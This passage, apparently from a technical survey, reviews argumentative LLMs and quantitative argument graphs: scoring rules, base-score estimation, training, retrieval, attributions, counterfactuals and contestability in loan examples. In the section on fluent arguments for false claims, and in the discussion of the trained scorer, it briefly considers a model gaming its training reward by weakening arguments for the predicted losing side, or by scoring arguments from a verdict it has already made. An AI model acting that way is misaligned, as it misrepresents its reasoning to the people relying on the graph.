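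Quadratic energy gave almost the same accuracies as DF-QuAD, and exactly the same ones at depth 1 with a neutral claim score. With one argument on each side, both rules score the claim above 0.5 whenever the supporter is stronger, so they lead to the same decision. They gave different results for the second loan applicant because that applicant had two reasons on one side.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Freedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, only on MedClaim, where it reached 85% accuracy both with a direct question and with chain-of-thought. The ArgLLM versions reached 83% and 80% with an estimated claim score, and 74% and 76% with a neutral one. The same group later tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on a task with three possible verdicts. It judged 63.5% of claims correctly when asked directly, and 58.5% when DF-QuAD computed the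 verdict from its arguments. So far, newer models are still more accurate when asked directly, though these tests include no model close to the current frontier.

### The base score as the weak point

At depth 1, an ArgLLM's graph has the same shape for every claim unless the model replies "N/A", so the verdict depends entirely on the base scores. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) examined whether more elaborate ways of measuring a model's confidence produce better base scores than asking it directly for a percentage.

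They compared direct prompting with three methods that ask the model for ten arguments instead of one and measure how much the ten agree:

- Semantic entropy groups the arguments that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge which arguments imply one another, and measures how widely the ten are scattered.
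- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, uses a second model to judge both how far the arguments imply one another and how far they contradict one another.

The comparison used the same three datasets and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. It tested each model on each dataset at both depths, with neutral and with estimated claim scores, for a total of 36 configurations. Semantic entropy could be computed for only 24 of them, because it requires probabilities that the software could not get from GPT-4o mini.

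Direct prompting gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 configurations, including one tie with LUQ, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. Of those 11, LUQ was best in nine and the other two methods in one each. Direct prompting trailed the best method by at most 2.8 points and led by as much as 14.6. It also needed the least computation, because the other methods require ten samples and a second model.

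The results for Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim at depth 1 show how an estimated claim score can hide bad base scores:

| Source of the arguments' base scores | Neutral claim score | Estimated claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.2% | 73.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 51.6% | 74.6% |
| Eccentricity | 50.4% | 71.4% |
| LUQ | 56.0% | 71.4% |

With a neutral claim score, semantic entropy and eccentricity did about as well as chance, so their base scores contained almost no information about whether the claim was true. The same two methods looked respectable when the claim score was estimated. Evaluations of ArgLLMs should therefore also report results with a neutral claim score, since that is the setting that tests the arguments.

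Agreement between samples may also be the wrong measure here. Ten different answers to a factual question suggest that the model is guessing, but ten different reasons for a claim may all be good. Zhou and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that consistency in meaning is hard to capture in long and contentious texts.

Zhou and colleagues tested only small models and ran each configuration once, which limits what the experiment can prove. They also had to convert the three methods' raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1, so they sorted the outputs into 20 groups of roughly equal size. This replaces each confidence with a rank, so about half of the arguments would get a base score below 0.5 even if nearly all of them were good. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion probably hurt these methods.

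Direct prompting performed best, but its percentages may still be poor base scores because the prompt combines two questions, whether the argument is true and how much it matters to the claim. "Kepler's works were once controversial" could be entirely true but barely relevant to a claim about a ban in Spain. DF-QuAD can represent both answers only in the base score. With the logistic rule, an argument's accuracy could set its base score and its relevance could set the weight of its edge.

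Language models are also bad at judging the quality of arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks that involve arguments, and found quality assessment the hardest of five skills. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, had an F1 score of 0.48 on this skill when given a few worked examples in the prompt. F1 combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

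Some of the errors were systematic. When Mistral 22B judged whether the first of two arguments was better or worse than the second, it chose "better" in 89% of cases. It also chose the middle of the scale in 83% of cases when rating single arguments. If a scorer gives nearly every argument the same middling score, the claim's final score stays close to its starting score. Judging argument quality differs from assigning base scores, however, and people also disagree about quality, so a low F1 score partly reflects the difficulty of defining a correct answer.

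### Documents and several models

In the Kepler example, Mixtral generated both arguments without retrieving any sources, so a reader who doubts that Kepler's works were controversial has no source to check. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues introduced ArgRAG in 2025. It combines argument graphs with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and a language model then works from them. Like the original ArgLLM, ArgRAG uses a language model without additional training and chooses between two verdicts.

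Retrieval gives the reader a source to check, but it makes the edges harder to determine. An ArgLLM requests either a supporting or an attacking argument, so the request determines the edge. Retrieved documents were not written to such a request, so the system has to classify each one from its text as supporting the claim, attacking it or irrelevant to it. A document can also be wrong, or repeat what another document says.

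Repetition is an even greater concern when several models contribute arguments. Görür, Rago and Toni proposed such a system in 2025 for judgemental forecasting, which means estimating the chances of future events when statistics alone are not enough. Forecasts suit this format well because a claim such as "the central bank will cut rates in March" has reasons for and against it, and different models may produce different ones.

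Suppose one model writes a supporting argument with a base score of 0.6 and an attacking argument with a base score of 0.7. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with a neutral score of 0.5 falls to 0.45. If a second model contributes the same supporting argument in different words, also with a score of 0.6, the two supporters combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim rises to 0.57. The forecast changes from "no" to "yes" without any new reason. Models trained on similar texts will often produce similar arguments, so such a system needs to merge duplicates before computing strengths.

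### Training the writer and the scorer

The language models in these systems are not trained to score arguments for DF-QuAD. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train the model to do this and add a third verdict, "uncertain". Their method, inference-time argumentation (ITA), uses graphs of depth 1 with any number of arguments on each side. The claim always starts at 0.5. A final strength of at least 2/3 means "true", at most 1/3 means "false", and anything in between means "uncertain".

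Training has three stages:

1. The scorer is a language model with a small additional network that turns its internal representation of an argument into a number between 0 and 1. This network first learns to imitate the percentages that the model gives when prompted.
2. The whole scorer then learns from claims with known verdicts. The target strength is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. DF-QuAD consists of simple formulas, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each base score would alter the claim's strength, and adjust the scorer accordingly.
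3. The writer learns by trial and error. It produces several sets of arguments for a claim, and each set earns 100 points if the resulting verdict is correct and fewer points the further the strength is from the correct range.

Freedman and colleagues tested ITA with Qwen3-8B on two datasets. TFU has 750 claims, divided equally among true, false and uncertain. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims, most of them false, so they report balanced accuracy for it, which weights the three verdicts equally. Guessing would score about 33% on either dataset.

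| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned on correct verdicts | 65.9% | 44.6% |
| Direct answer, trained by trial and error | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, no training | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Arguments, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments, trained writer and scorer | 66.8% | 45.8% |

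The trained scorer in the table is the version that did best on separate validation claims. It improved on the untrained arguments by about nine points on TFU and five on AVeriTeC, and brought the argument-based system level with the direct ones. Its lead of less than two points over the best direct system on TFU could easily be due to chance. Training the writer helped much less, and using the trained writer and scorer together was slightly worse than using the trained scorer alone. Freedman and colleagues suggest this is because the scorer had not learned from the kind of arguments the trained writer produces.

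Much of the scorer's improvement depended on learning from arguments by GPT-5, a stronger model. A scorer trained the same way on Qwen3-8B's own arguments reached only 58.8% on TFU, practically the same as with no training.

The TFU result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the true and false claims come from StrategyClaim and the uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics. A system could do well by detecting claims that sound like debate topics, without weighing any arguments. The training claims have the same weakness, since their uncertain examples also come from a separate source. AVeriTeC is the better test, and no system reached 50% on it.

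The new verdict has its own problem, caused by DF-QuAD's saturation. If a claim has one supporter with a base score of 0.9 and one attacker with 0.5, its strength is 0.70 and the verdict is "true". With three such supporters and three such attackers, the supporters combine to 0.999 and the attackers to 0.875, so the claim's strength falls to 0.56 and the verdict becomes "uncertain". The verdict changes even though the balance of quality is the same and only the number of arguments differs.

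"Uncertain" can also mean that the arguments on both sides are strong, or that they are all weak, since both cases give a strength near 0.5. A reader can't tell a real controversy from a lack of knowledge by the verdict alone, but can by looking at the base scores in the graph.

Training for correct verdicts can make the base scores reflect argument quality less well. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write groups of four arguments in descending order of quality, then measured how closely the scores matched that order, with 1 for perfect agreement. Untrained scores reached 0.88. The trained scorer in the table reached only 0.71, although its verdicts were more accurate. Training also for the correct order and for consistency between paraphrases raised agreement to 0.92, but accuracy on TFU fell to 58.4%.

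A possible reason is that the scorer is given the claim along with each argument. If it can detect that the claim is true, it can do well in training by giving every supporting argument a high score, good or bad. The verdict would still be calculated from the base scores, as promised, but those scores would reflect a judgment of the claim that the scorer had already made. Freedman and colleagues did not test for this, which could be done by giving the scorer a silly argument for a true claim and checking whether it still gets a high score.

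### Drawing the right edges

All of this assumes that an edge labelled as a support really is one. In the Kepler example, if the argument with a base score of 0.85 had actually counted against the claim, labelling it correctly would have given the two attackers a combined strength of 0.955 and the claim a strength of 0.03 instead of 0.75. An ArgLLM has some protection against this because the scoring prompt includes how well the argument supports the claim, so a mislabelled argument should get a low score if the scorer is accurate.

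On the 16 ArgBench tasks that involve finding arguments in a text and connecting them, GPT-4.1 had a mean F1 score of 0.60 with examples in the prompt. This is at best a rough guide to how well a model can label attacks and supports, because only four of the tasks require telling the two apart. Several others require marking exactly where an argument begins and ends, which an ArgLLM never has to do. GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 on a group of tasks about an argument's perspective, two of which involve deciding whether a claim is for or against a topic. At these scores, the labels on a graph of retrieved documents would still need checking.

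A common remedy is to have another language model review the graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They started with argument graphs that people had already drawn for 112 short texts, and damaged copies of them by removing a required field, giving two items the same identifier, making an edge point to something that did not exist, or making arguments support one another in a circle. The model checked every graph three times.

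The language model detected between 96% and 100% of the defects of each kind in at least one of the three checks. But it objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and it gave different verdicts on identical input for about 6% of the undamaged graphs. An ordinary program finds every defect of all four kinds in about a millisecond, while the model takes nearly three seconds. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak note that other researchers have found language models less reliable on larger graphs.

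The false alarms were more frequent on graphs with exceptions than on those without (13.8% against 5.6%). An exception undercuts an argument, as the bank error does in the loan graph, but the reviewer sometimes treated it as a reason in favour. This weakness matters because showing undercutting is one of the main reasons to draw a graph.

Bąba and Chudziak also gave the model the correct structure of each graph and had it fill in the details. It never used an invalid value in 385 arguments when they had listed the permitted ones, as they did for whether an argument is for or against its conclusion. When they had only asked it to use a well-known classification, 24 of the 112 graphs contained invented categories. A fixed list therefore prevents malformed graphs, but the model can still choose the wrong value from the list, such as "for" where "against" would be correct.

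Bąba and Chudziak recommend using ordinary software to detect malformed graphs and reserving the language model for checking whether each edge matches the meaning of the text. They did not measure how well a language model does this second task.

### Fluent arguments for false claims

Debate can be informative partly because a person who has to defend a false claim may run out of things to say, but a language model rarely does. The option to reply "N/A" does not help much, because the prompt for writing arguments explains it in terms of whether the claim has a non-zero probability of being true, and almost any claim does.

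If a model can always produce an argument for each side, the existence of an argument is not evidence. Only the difference between the arguments' base scores can separate true claims from false ones. The neutral setting at depth 1 measures this, because its verdict is correct when the argument for the right side gets the higher score. On MedClaim, the seven smaller models reached the correct verdict on 55% of claims on average, barely better than chance. GPT-4o did so on 74%, although it judged 85% of the same claims correctly when asked directly. It evidently scored some arguments for the wrong side above those for the right side on claims it could have judged correctly without them.

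Models also have difficulty naming what is wrong with a bad argument. Of the three open models that Ajjour and colleagues examined closely, Llama 3.3 70B was the best at sorting fallacious sentences into 13 types, with an F1 score of 0.51. Its score for recognizing personal attacks was 0.87, but a fluent argument for a false claim is unlikely to contain anything so obvious.

Deeper graphs are meant to solve this problem by having the model attack its own bad arguments, but the model can write a fluent objection to a good argument as easily as to a bad one. This may be why a second layer improved accuracy so little. Training the model is not a clear solution either. ITA rewards it only for the final verdict, so it could receive full reward by weakening the argument for whichever side it predicts will lose. The graph would then give the correct verdict but misrepresent the case for the losing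 side.

A base score could account for fluency by reflecting how often the model writes equally impressive arguments for false claims. In an invented example, the model's supporting argument scores 0.8 or more for 60% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones in a set with known answers. A score in that range then multiplies the odds that a new claim is true by 60/45, or about 1.33, which raises the probability of a claim with even odds from 0.50 to 0.57. DF-QuAD would use a score of 0.8 directly as the argument's strength and raise the same claim to 0.90.

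## Explaining and contesting the score of an argument graph

A reader can easily trace the repayment score of 0.75 through the four arguments of the loan graph. The SpArX graph of the forest network still had about 46,000 edges after merging, too many to trace a score through by eye. Even with a small graph, a reader may want to know which argument mattered most, what would have reversed the verdict, or how to object to it.

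### How much each argument contributed

Kampik and colleagues compare ways to measure how much an argument x contributes to the strength of the topic argument c. The main ones are:

- Removal: delete x, recalculate, and subtract the new strength of c from the old one.
- Shapley value: add the arguments to the graph one at a time, note how much c changes when x arrives, and average this over every possible order of arrival. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it.
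- Gradient: find the rate at which c's strength changes as x's base score increases slightly, ∂σ(c)/∂τ(x).

In the loan graph, the base scores are 0.8 for s (steady income), 0.6 for a (missed payments), and 0.5 for both b (the bank error) and c. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of c is then

σ(c) = 0.5 + 0.5·(τ(s) − τ(a)·(1 − τ(b))) = 0.75.

Without s the strength would be 0.35, without a it would be 0.90, and without b it would be 0.60. Subtracting each of these from 0.75 gives the removal scores. For the Shapley values, adding s raises c by 0.40 in any order. Adding a lowers c by 0.30 if b is not yet present and by 0.15 if it is, an average of 0.225. Adding b raises c by 0.15 if a is already present and has no effect otherwise, an average of 0.075. These figures are calculated from the invented loan scores and come from no published source.

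| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (steady income) | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| a (missed payments) | −0.15 | −0.225 | −0.25 |
| b (bank error) | +0.15 | +0.075 | +0.30 |
| Sum | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.55 |

The arguments raised c from 0.50 to 0.75, and only the Shapley values add up to this change of 0.25. The removal scores add up to 0.40 because they count the effect of b on a twice, once in a's score, which it brings closer to zero, and again as the whole of b's score. The Shapley value splits this effect equally between a and b. Gradients are rates, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to the change in c.

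The gradients also rank b above a. A little more belief in the bank error would help the applicant more than a little more belief in the missed payments would hurt, because b already cancels half of any increase in a. If the applicant had time to collect one more document, further proof of income would still help most, because it has the largest gradient, followed by proof of the bank error. Kampik and colleagues considered a principle they call proximity, under which b could never count for more than a, since b affects c only through a. They found that this principle fails in very simple cases, and the gradients violate it in the loan graph.

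A variant of removal first deletes the edges that point to x, so x gets credit only for its own base score. With this variant, the contribution of argument a is −0.30 instead of −0.15, because b no longer weakens a. This is closer to what a loan officer might mean by asking how bad the missed payments are in themselves.

### Why no measure satisfies every principle

Kampik and colleagues turned such expectations into principles and checked whether they hold for graphs without cycles under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy, the Euler-based rule and two variants.

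| Principle | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributions add up to the change in the topic argument's strength | No | Yes | No |
| If that strength has changed, at least one contribution isn't zero | Not under DF-QuAD | Yes | Not under DF-QuAD |
| A contribution equals the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No |
| A contribution gives the effect of a small change in the base score | No | No | Yes |
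| An argument with no path to the topic argument contributes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The logistic rule used in translating neural networks is not among the five. But most of the "yes" entries follow directly from the definitions, so they should hold for the logistic rule too.

Some of these principles can require opposite signs for the same argument. Kampik and colleagues show this with an argument that supports one supporter and two attackers of the topic argument, c. In a loan application, it could be that the applicant has just moved for a new job, which supports "the applicant has a higher salary" but also "the applicant is on probation" and "the applicant has moving costs". If those three have base scores of 0 and get all their strength from the new job argument, whose base score is e, then the strength of c under DF-QuAD is 0.5 − 0.5·e·(1 − e).

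With e at 0.7, c has a strength of 0.395. Deleting the new job would raise it to 0.5, so the removal score is −0.105. But increasing e slightly would also raise c (the gradient is +0.2), because the two attackers together are close to saturation and the only supporter isn't. The new job has therefore hurt the applicant even though stronger evidence of it would help, and a single signed number can't express both effects.

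Removal and gradients can also make many arguments look irrelevant even when their combined effect is large. Kampik and colleagues give a topic argument with a base score of 0.5 up to 20 supporters of strength 1 and score it with quadratic energy. With ten supporters, its strength is about 0.995, an increase of 0.495. Deleting one supporter changes the strength by only about 0.001, so the ten removal scores add up to only about 0.01. The Shapley value gives each supporter about 0.05.

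The drawback of the Shapley value is how much computation it takes. Removal recalculates the topic argument's strength once per argument, while an exact Shapley value requires that strength in every subset of the graph. Twenty arguments besides the topic argument have more than a million subsets, so for a merged network with 500 neurons, a program could only estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

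The choice of measure should therefore depend on the reader's question. Removal suits an auditor who asks whether the decision would have been different without a given argument, and the gradient suits somebody deciding where more evidence would help. A bank that wants to tell an applicant how the arguments produced the final score needs the Shapley value, because the other two measures leave part of the score unexplained or count it twice.

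### Attributions for edges

A reader may accept an argument but doubt that it matters to the conclusion. For example, the steady income may be real but a poor predictor of repayment. Measuring the influence of the edge from s to c is then more useful than measuring the influence of s.

In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give every edge a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies the strength of the argument at the start of the edge before the scoring rule combines the arguments for and against. They treat a base score as the belief in an argument and an edge weight as its relevance. They define an edge's attribution as the gradient of the topic argument's strength with respect to that edge's weight.

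With all weights at 1, the edges from s, a and b in the loan graph get +0.40, −0.15 and +0.15. These match the removal scores because the strength of c changes linearly with each weight, and each argument has only one outgoing edge, so deleting that edge has the same effect as deleting the argument. The new job, however, has three outgoing edges. With e at 0.7, the edge to the higher salary gets +0.35, and the edges to the probation and the moving costs get −0.105 each. The edge scores show that the new job has both positive and negative effects, which a single score for the argument would hide.

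Yin and colleagues prove that the sign of an edge's attribution is predictable if only one path leads from that edge to the topic argument. In that case, for example, an attack on an attacker never counts against the topic argument, and changing the edge's weight can't turn a positive attribution negative. They give no such guarantee for edges that reach the topic argument along several paths, which include most edges in graphs translated from fully connected networks with more than one hidden layer. Edge gradients are still practical for large graphs, because computing all of them takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

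### What would have to change

Attributions explain the current score, but they don't show what would reverse the verdict. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the base scores that would reverse it.

In the loan example, c's own base score stays at 0.5, because changing it would bypass the reasons. With a threshold of 0.5, the only single change that reverses the prediction is lowering the base score of s from 0.8 to below 0.3. Complete certainty about the missed payments (raising a to 1) still leaves c at 0.65, and complete disbelief in the bank error (lowering b to 0) leaves it at 0.60, so neither change alone is enough. None of the three attributions shows which single changes would reverse the prediction.

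The smallest change depends on how one measures it. If one adds up the changes to s, a and b, the smallest is to lower s alone by slightly more than 0.5. If one squares the changes before adding them, spreading them out gives a smaller total, for example by setting s to 0.54, a to 0.78 and b to 0.30, which takes c to about 0.497. However, a person would find the first counterfactual much easier to use.

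Another limitation is that the smallest change may be one the applicant can't make. The second loan applicant was refused with a DF-QuAD score of 0.475. With c's own base score again fixed at 0.5, the smallest single change that would reverse the refusal is to lower the score of the missed payments from 0.8 to below 0.75, but the applicant can't undo missed payments. Raising the score of the savings from 0.5 to above 0.6 is a larger change, but the applicant can save more money. A useful method would have to take into account which arguments people can do something about.

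*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to counterfactual explanations as a means of redress. Such explanations presuppose that the decision is correct and show the person how to adapt to it, although the data behind it may be wrong or incomplete. For example, advice to earn more does not help an applicant who needs the bank to remove somebody else's missed payments from their file. Counterfactual explanations are also given once, with no chance to ask further questions, and do not show the steps that led to the decision.

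### One exchange at a time

A graph too large to take in at once can be easier to follow as a debate. A dispute tree records a debate between a proponent, who defends the topic argument, and an opponent. The opponent may raise every attack on the proponent's arguments, and the proponent needs one answer to each.

In the attack-only version of the loan graph, the proponent states c, the opponent replies with the missed payments, and the proponent answers with the bank error, b. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins and c is in the grounded extension. If the bank denies the error, the opponent can use the denial against b. The proponent can only answer the denial by repeating b, so the debate never ends. This is why the grounded extension of the disputed loan is empty, though people who have had similar arguments will probably find the tree more intuitive than the extension.

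A dispute tree shows which side makes the last unanswered argument, but not how much weight that argument carries. In the tree, the bank error defeats the missed payments outright, while under DF-QuAD it only halves their strength. The tree also leaves out the steady income, because it includes only attacks and the steady income is a support. Using a dispute tree to explain a scored graph therefore requires adding both the numbers and the supports.

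Once the arguments appear one at a time, their order affects the impression they make. Ganguly and colleagues study dialogues as sequences of growing graphs. They call a topic argument safe if its strength meets the threshold at every step, live if it meets the threshold at the end, and oscillating if it crosses the threshold along the way. Suppose a system starts with c alone at 0.50 and then introduces the other arguments:

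| Order | Strength of c after each argument |
|---|---|
| Income, missed payments, bank error | 0.90, 0.60, 0.75 |
| Missed payments, bank error, income | 0.20, 0.35, 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, c is live in both dialogues but safe only in the first. A user who stops the second dialogue after two arguments gets the opposite verdict. A system could avoid this by giving the final score at the start and using the dialogue only to explain it. Ganguly and colleagues can rule out such threshold crossings if no new argument attacks or supports an old one, but that condition excludes nearly every useful dialogue.

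*Towards a Deeper Understanding*, by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, presents a dialogue system that explains predictions about credit and diabetes. For a refused loan, the system first names the input with the largest Shapley value, which here measures how much an input influences the prediction model. It then offers to explain why that input is relevant. If the user agrees, it picks an argument at random from a tree of supporting and attacking arguments under a claim such as "savings are relevant for acquiring a credit". It moves down the tree as the conversation continues, goes back up when it runs out of arguments, and never repeats an argument.

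These trees come from documents about lending rather than from the model. Feustel and colleagues extracted the arguments automatically, partly from texts that language models had written and people had checked against sources. They then edited the trees by hand, including to correct the labels of some attacks and supports. A reason the dialogue gives for caring about savings can therefore be sensible but have played no part in the prediction. The dialogue can also fail to answer the question, as in the paper's sample conversation, where a user asks how the duration of the loan affects acceptance and the answer is about loans for home improvements.

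In a study with 80 participants, Feustel and colleagues gave some a model trained on correct labels and others a model trained on reversed labels. They hoped the additional arguments would make the first model's predictions more convincing and expose the second's mistakes. They report that the arguments increased agreement with the AI's decisions, though the effect differed between the two topics. They also warn that people may accept flawed decisions uncritically. A dialogue in which only the system contributes arguments is poorly suited to preventing this.

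Rago, Li and Toni proposed argumentative exchanges in 2023 for cases in which the user also has arguments. In this approach, the system and the user each have an argument graph, and the explanation is an attempt to resolve a conflict between them. The approach also accounts for the user's cognitive biases. Leofante and colleagues consider it especially promising.

Suppose a loan officer has never heard of the bank error and gives the steady income only 0.5. The officer's graph then gives c a strength of 0.45, while the system's graph gives it 0.75. The useful argument for the system to contribute is b, the bank error, because the officer already knows about the income. If the officer gives b a base score of 0.5, the officer's strength for c rises to 0.60, and the officer and the system agree on the verdict but not on the exact strength. If the officer gives b only 0.1, c reaches 0.48 and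 the disagreement remains, but the exchange has shown that it depends on the bank error.

### Contesting a decision

The officer in this exchange may be right, in which case the system should change. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. Leofante and colleagues argue that for such a right to work, the system must explain its decisions, the person objecting must give grounds, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to redress whatever the objection shows to be wrong.

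Their main example is also a loan. A bank's model approves applicants who are continuously employed, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks, and refuses the rest. It therefore refuses an applicant who took parental leave. A list of feature importances would show that the career break counted against the applicant. The rules also show that the model treats a break as the end of continuous employment, and the applicant can object to that step. The bank could fix this by adding an exception for parental leave.

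An objection can concern the output, the reasoning behind it, or the model as a whole. An applicant can contest the refusal without being given an explanation, but needs to see the reasoning to object to the step about career breaks. A regulator who believes the bank's idea of continuous employment is biased needs an explanation that covers every applicant.

Leofante and colleagues describe computational argumentation as "ideally and uniquely suited" to these tasks. The example doesn't establish that, because its rules are ordinary if-then rules, which the applicant could contest in the same way without an argument graph. Argumentation does add a standard way to attach the objection. "The break was parental leave" becomes an argument that attacks the step from the break to the refusal, and the scoring rule or the grounded extension recalculates the outcome. This is convenient, but "uniquely"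 is too strong. As evidence, Leofante and colleagues offer separate methods for explanation, revision and dialogue, and they say that combining these into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

*ArgLLM-App* is a working system of this kind for claims that a language model argues about. Its web page shows the graph for a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". To avoid overwhelming users, the graph has at most two layers, with up to four supporters and four attackers per argument. Users can change an argument's base score with a slider, add a supporter or attacker with a button, or upload a PDF for the language model to draw on. They can also type an objection in the chat, which the app turns into an argument and attaches in the right place. The app then recalculates the claim's strength.

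These controls can strongly affect a claim's score. Because DF-QuAD saturates, a user can keep a claim from falling below its base score by adding one supporter with a score of 1. The scoring rule is also a setting, and switching it from DF-QuAD to quadratic energy would by itself approve the second loan applicant.

Yin and colleagues automate this kind of editing. Their method starts from the strength that a user wants for the topic argument and searches for edge weights that produce it:

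1. Increase each edge weight by 0.00001 and recalculate, to estimate the edge's gradient.
2. Move every weight in the direction that brings the topic argument closer to the target, and move it further the larger its gradient is. Keep all weights between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target, or give up after 1,000 rounds and try again from another starting point.

They also prove which targets are possible. The highest attainable strength comes from setting all supports to 1 and all attacks to 0. The lowest comes from setting the attacks on the topic argument to 1 and the supports for it to 0, while leaving its attackers fully supported and unattacked. Every value in between is attainable, so the loan's strength can be anything from 0.20 to 0.90.

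In tests on random graphs, the method reached its target every time, but the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, which is about as easy as a target can be. Graphs built to resemble recommender systems had up to 100 arguments, and those built to resemble neural networks had up to 65 arguments and 904 edges. The slowest group of graphs took 12.5 seconds on average.

In the example that introduces the problem, a film has a score of 0.827, and a user who dislikes it wants 0.3. The published strengths imply that no weights between 0 and 1 can bring the score below about 0.77, because most of it comes from the film's base score and the only direct attacker, the writing, has a strength of 0.02. The user can say they have no interest in the acting or the themes and still be recommended the film. To contest the recommendation successfully, they would have to dispute the base score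 or add a new argument.

### Justified corrections and forced answers

For a film recommendation, users can legitimately adjust the weights to get the result they want, because the weights represent their own taste. That justification doesn't apply to a loan applicant. The second applicant would want a score above 0.5. The supports already have the maximum weight, so the method of Yin and colleagues would reduce the weight of the missed payments, and lowering it from 1 to 0.93 is enough for approval. The method doesn't check whether missed payments deserve less weight.

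The same applicant could instead add the argument that the missed payments were a bank error. If this argument has a base score of 0.5, the score of the missed payments falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and c rises to 0.675, which also reverses the verdict. A changed weight is a bare assertion that nobody can attack within the graph, but the loan officer can investigate the claim of a bank error. If the account records contradict it, the officer can attack it with an argument of strength 0.9. The score of the missed payments then rises to 0.76, c falls to 0.495, and the bank refuses the loan again.

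Leofante and colleagues similarly require grounds for every contestation and expect the system to assess them, but they give no test for deciding when an objection has succeeded. The requirement is also easy to meet formally, because a language model can write grounds for anything. It protects the decision only if somebody other than the applicant sets the base score of the new argument, or can at least attack it. ArgLLM-App leaves both tasks to the same user, who can move a slider without giving a reason. That is fine for exploring one's own view of a claim but unsuitable for a dispute between two parties.

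A correction can also be tested on other cases. If the bank uses the same weights for everyone, discounting missed payments for one applicant discounts them for all. Yin and colleagues propose, as future work, finding weights that give the right strengths in several cases at once, which would catch many forced answers. Suppose an earlier borrower had the same arguments and scores as the second applicant and defaulted. Any set of weights would give both the same result, so the applicant would have to add an argument that states a relevant difference between them.

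The past cases also need trustworthy outcomes. A bank that tested corrections against its own earlier decisions would reject any objection to a mistake it had made consistently, such as refusing everyone who took parental leave. The bank can instead use repayment records for the loans it granted, but it has no such records for the people it refused.

A justified correction to the graph changes the decision only if the graph determines the decision. In an ArgLLM the verdict is computed from the graph, so an edit changes the verdict immediately. If the graph is a post-hoc explanation of a neural network, somebody has to modify the network to reflect the correction. Leofante and colleagues give the example of FIND, a 2020 method for text classifiers. It shows people word clouds for individual neurons, lets them switch off the neurons that respond to the wrong things, and then trains the rest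 of the model further. This works only if the word clouds describe the neurons correctly. Similarly, if the graph is unfaithful, the applicant might successfully contest a step that the model never took.

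## Whether the argument graph reflects the model

A post-hoc graph may return answers that differ from the model's, which is a failure of input-output faithfulness. It may also reach the same answers through a different process, which is a failure of structural faithfulness and is harder to detect.

### Right answers by the wrong route

The XOR function gives a small example. Two networks compute it with two hidden ReLU neurons each:

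- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂.
- Network B: g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), g₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = g₁ − 2g₂.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ in A | g₁, g₂ in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Suppose A is the model and we explain it with the graph of B. When both inputs are 1, the graph shows a strong reason for the output and an objection that cancels it, but in A there was no reason for the output. An engineer who relied on this graph would also expect switching off the second hidden neuron to change the answer only when both inputs are 1. In A, it changes the answer for (1, 0) instead.

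Not everybody would call this a fault. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) discusses an axiom, proposed by other researchers, that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs must get the same attributions. The paper describes the axiom as partly questionable, because internal differences can matter to someone debugging a model. An applicant who only wants to know which inputs would change the decision could use either graph, provided the networks agree on every input that can occur. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the networks don't always agree. For (0.5, 0.5), A returns 0 and B returns 1.

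### Measuring both kinds of error

Ayoobi and colleagues define a measure for each kind of error in SpArX, their method of merging similar neurons. Write M(x, v) for the activation of neuron v in the original network on input x, and μ(x, v) for its activation in the compressed one. Input-output unfaithfulness is

G = Σₓ Σᵥ (M(x, v) − μ(x, v))²,

summed over every input x in a dataset and every output neuron v. Structural unfaithfulness compares each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it:

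Gₛ = Σₓ Σ_C Σᵥ (M(x, v) − μ(x, C))²,

where C runs over the groups in all hidden layers, v runs over the neurons in C, and each output neuron counts as a group of its own. Lower is better for both. For a local explanation, each input's contribution also gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input being explained.

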